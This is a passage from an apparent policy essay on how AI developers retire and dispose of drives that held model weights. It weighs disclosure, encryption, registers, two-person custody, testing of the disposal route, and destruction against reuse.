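AI companies also publish frameworks that link a model's capabilities to the protections it needs. RAND observed in 2024 that these frameworks often defined their security levels by the attackers a model should withstand, but didn't yet include concrete plans for security measures. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish such frameworks. A commitment to stop a certain class of attackers should cover discarded drives, since those attackers could buy one. But readers can't tell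 from the commitment alone whether the company shreds its drives, erases them or returns them under warranty.

The strength of the evidence depends on who has checked the practice.

| Evidence | Example | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Stated practice | Google describes tracking its storage equipment by barcode from purchase to destruction | The company has described a procedure in public |
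| Audited practice | An independent auditor tests a provider's media disposal, which AWS says some of its compliance programs allow | Someone outside the company has checked the procedure, and perhaps a sample of drives |
| No statement | A security policy covers access to weights but not retired drives | Nothing about how the company disposes of drives |

Google and Microsoft both develop AI models and describe how they dispose of drives in their clouds. Those descriptions are mainly about customers' data, so it is unclear whether the same procedure covers the drives that hold the companies' own models.

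A company may also have a good reason to stay silent. For SL4, RAND advises developers to treat details of the system that protects their weights as sensitive. But some facts about disposal would do little to help an attacker. A developer could publish which standard it follows, the lowest sanitization level it accepts for weights, and how many drives it retired and destroyed in a year. A report that 2,000 drives were retired and 1,998 were confirmed destroyed would be more informative than a promise to dispose of all media securely, because outsiders could ask what happened to the other two.

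### Which practice stops which failure

Each of the practices in the next table stops one kind of failure well and leaves others open.

| Practice | Failure it stops | Failure it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption before the first write, with the key kept elsewhere | Someone reads a lost, stolen or failed drive | A copy of the key survives, or a program saves decrypted weights on an unencrypted drive | Key servers, and the risk of losing the only key |
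| A register of copies and drives | A drive leaves without anyone knowing that it held weights | Someone makes a copy and doesn't record it | Staff time, and software that follows files as they move |
| Short retention | Old checkpoints build up on drives and tapes | Deleted files remain on the media | Fewer earlier versions to study or return to |
| On-site destruction | A contractor loses or resells an intact drive | A drive disappears before destruction, or the pieces are too large | Machines or contractor visits, and lost resale value |
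| No drive returns | A manufacturer or leasing company receives readable data | A server goes back with a forgotten drive inside | Replacement drives or a retention contract |
| Verified erasure | An erase command fails, or a technician uses the wrong one | A failed drive can't run the command, or faulty firmware passes the check | Time for each drive, and laboratory tests on samples |
| Two-person custody | One employee steals or swaps a drive | Two people cooperate, or both follow a bad procedure | A second person for every transfer |

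Encryption should come first because it still works when people lose track of a drive. A register comes next, since staff can't destroy, erase or hold back a drive they don't know about. Short retention is the weakest of the seven practices for retired drives, although it reduces the number of backups and tapes staff must find later.

RAND's concept of independent security layers is useful for testing how well these practices work together. A layer counts as independent only if the developer believes it would hold even if every other layer failed. SL3 calls for two such layers, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. For a retired drive, encryption with an external key and on-site destruction come close to being two independent layers, because destruction protects the weights if the encryption is flawed, and encryption protects them if the drive goes missing on the way to the shredder.

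Encryption and cryptographic erase both fail if someone finds a surviving copy of the key, so a developer that counted them as two independent layers would overestimate its protection.

Even practices that look independent can fail for the same reason. Suppose a developer retires 2,000 drives a year, loses track of one in 1,000, and has failed to encrypt 2% of them. If the mistakes were unrelated, it would lose two drives a year, but a readable one only about once in 25 years. But a server that a research team set up on its own may be missing from both the register and the encryption system. If half of the lost drives came from such servers, the developer would lose one readable drive a year.

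Securing unmanaged machines is therefore a higher priority than making small improvements to a well-run storage cluster. A developer could give network access only to servers that are on the register and fully encrypted. RAND similarly recommends at SL3 that devices must comply with security policies before they can join the network.

Two-person custody matters most after a drive leaves the rack and before it is shredded, when it is intact, small and easy to hide. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a US Navy contractor who went to prison for stealing almost $600,000 worth of computer equipment. Having a second person sign for each drive makes this kind of theft harder. It works best if the two people report to different managers, so that no one manager can tell both to skip a step.

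Developers should also test the whole disposal process. At SL4, RAND recommends that a team start from the secure environment that stores the weights and look for ways to get information out. Such a team could send a few drives with harmless test files through the disposal route, then check whether each drive reached the shredder, whether anyone noticed a missing one, and whether the certificates matched. This would test the people and paperwork that failed at Morgan Stanley, which a laboratory examination of erased chips can't do.

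### Destruction or reuse

Destroying every drive is the simplest rule to follow and to check, and it gives the best protection against state agencies.

The case for reuse is strongest for planned replacements, because most of those drives still work. Making a new drive takes energy, water and raw materials, and grinding up a working one wastes its remaining life. The fine, mixed debris is also harder to recycle than whole parts. When drives are scarce, a developer that destroys working ones may have to wait for replacements or leave servers idle.

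Lost resale value is a weaker argument against destroying drives when the developer is large. If a used drive sold for $500, destroying 2,000 a year would give up $1 million, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. A university or small company that trains models on a few servers might feel the loss more, but it is less likely to hold weights that a state would try to steal.

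Reuse can be safer than destruction in one respect, because a drive that staff erase and keep in the same server doesn't have to be stored or transported for shredding. A policy of destroying every drive can create a locked cage full of intact drives, which is an attractive target if staff don't erase them first. Developers that choose destruction should therefore still erase working drives before removing them.

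A developer can get much of the benefit of reuse without letting drives leave its custody. It could move erased drives from inference servers to other systems with equally strict access rules, and destroy them only when they wear out. If this extended the average life of a drive from five years to seven, a fleet of 10,000 would retire about 1,429 drives a year instead of 2,000, or 29% fewer. The gain would be smaller for solid-state drives already worn by years of heavy checkpoint writing.

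Developers can destroy the parts that store data and still recycle other hardware. The magnets and metal case of a conventional hard disk don't store user data, so staff can remove them before destroying the platters and any chips. A developer can also resell its accelerators even if it destroys every drive in the server.

Reuse outside the company is harder to justify for drives that have held weights. The seller gains a few hundred dollars, while a mistake could release a model permanently, and much of the harm would fall on other people. Better evidence of erasure could change this, and it would be reasonable to accept the signed record from a L.O.C.K. drive if the drive held encrypted fragments of a less dangerous model. Destruction is still the better choice for a drive that held a complete copy of a model that could help someone cause large-scale harm.

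Keeping weights on separate drives from the start reduces the waste. Under RAND's SL3, weights are stored only on dedicated devices, so the rest of the fleet should never hold any. If a developer replaced its 10,000 drives every five years and dedicated 3,000 of them to weights, it would retire about 2,000 drives a year and destroy about 600 of those. It could purge and sell the other 1,400, provided their other contents allowed it and regular searches had found no stray copies of the weights on them.
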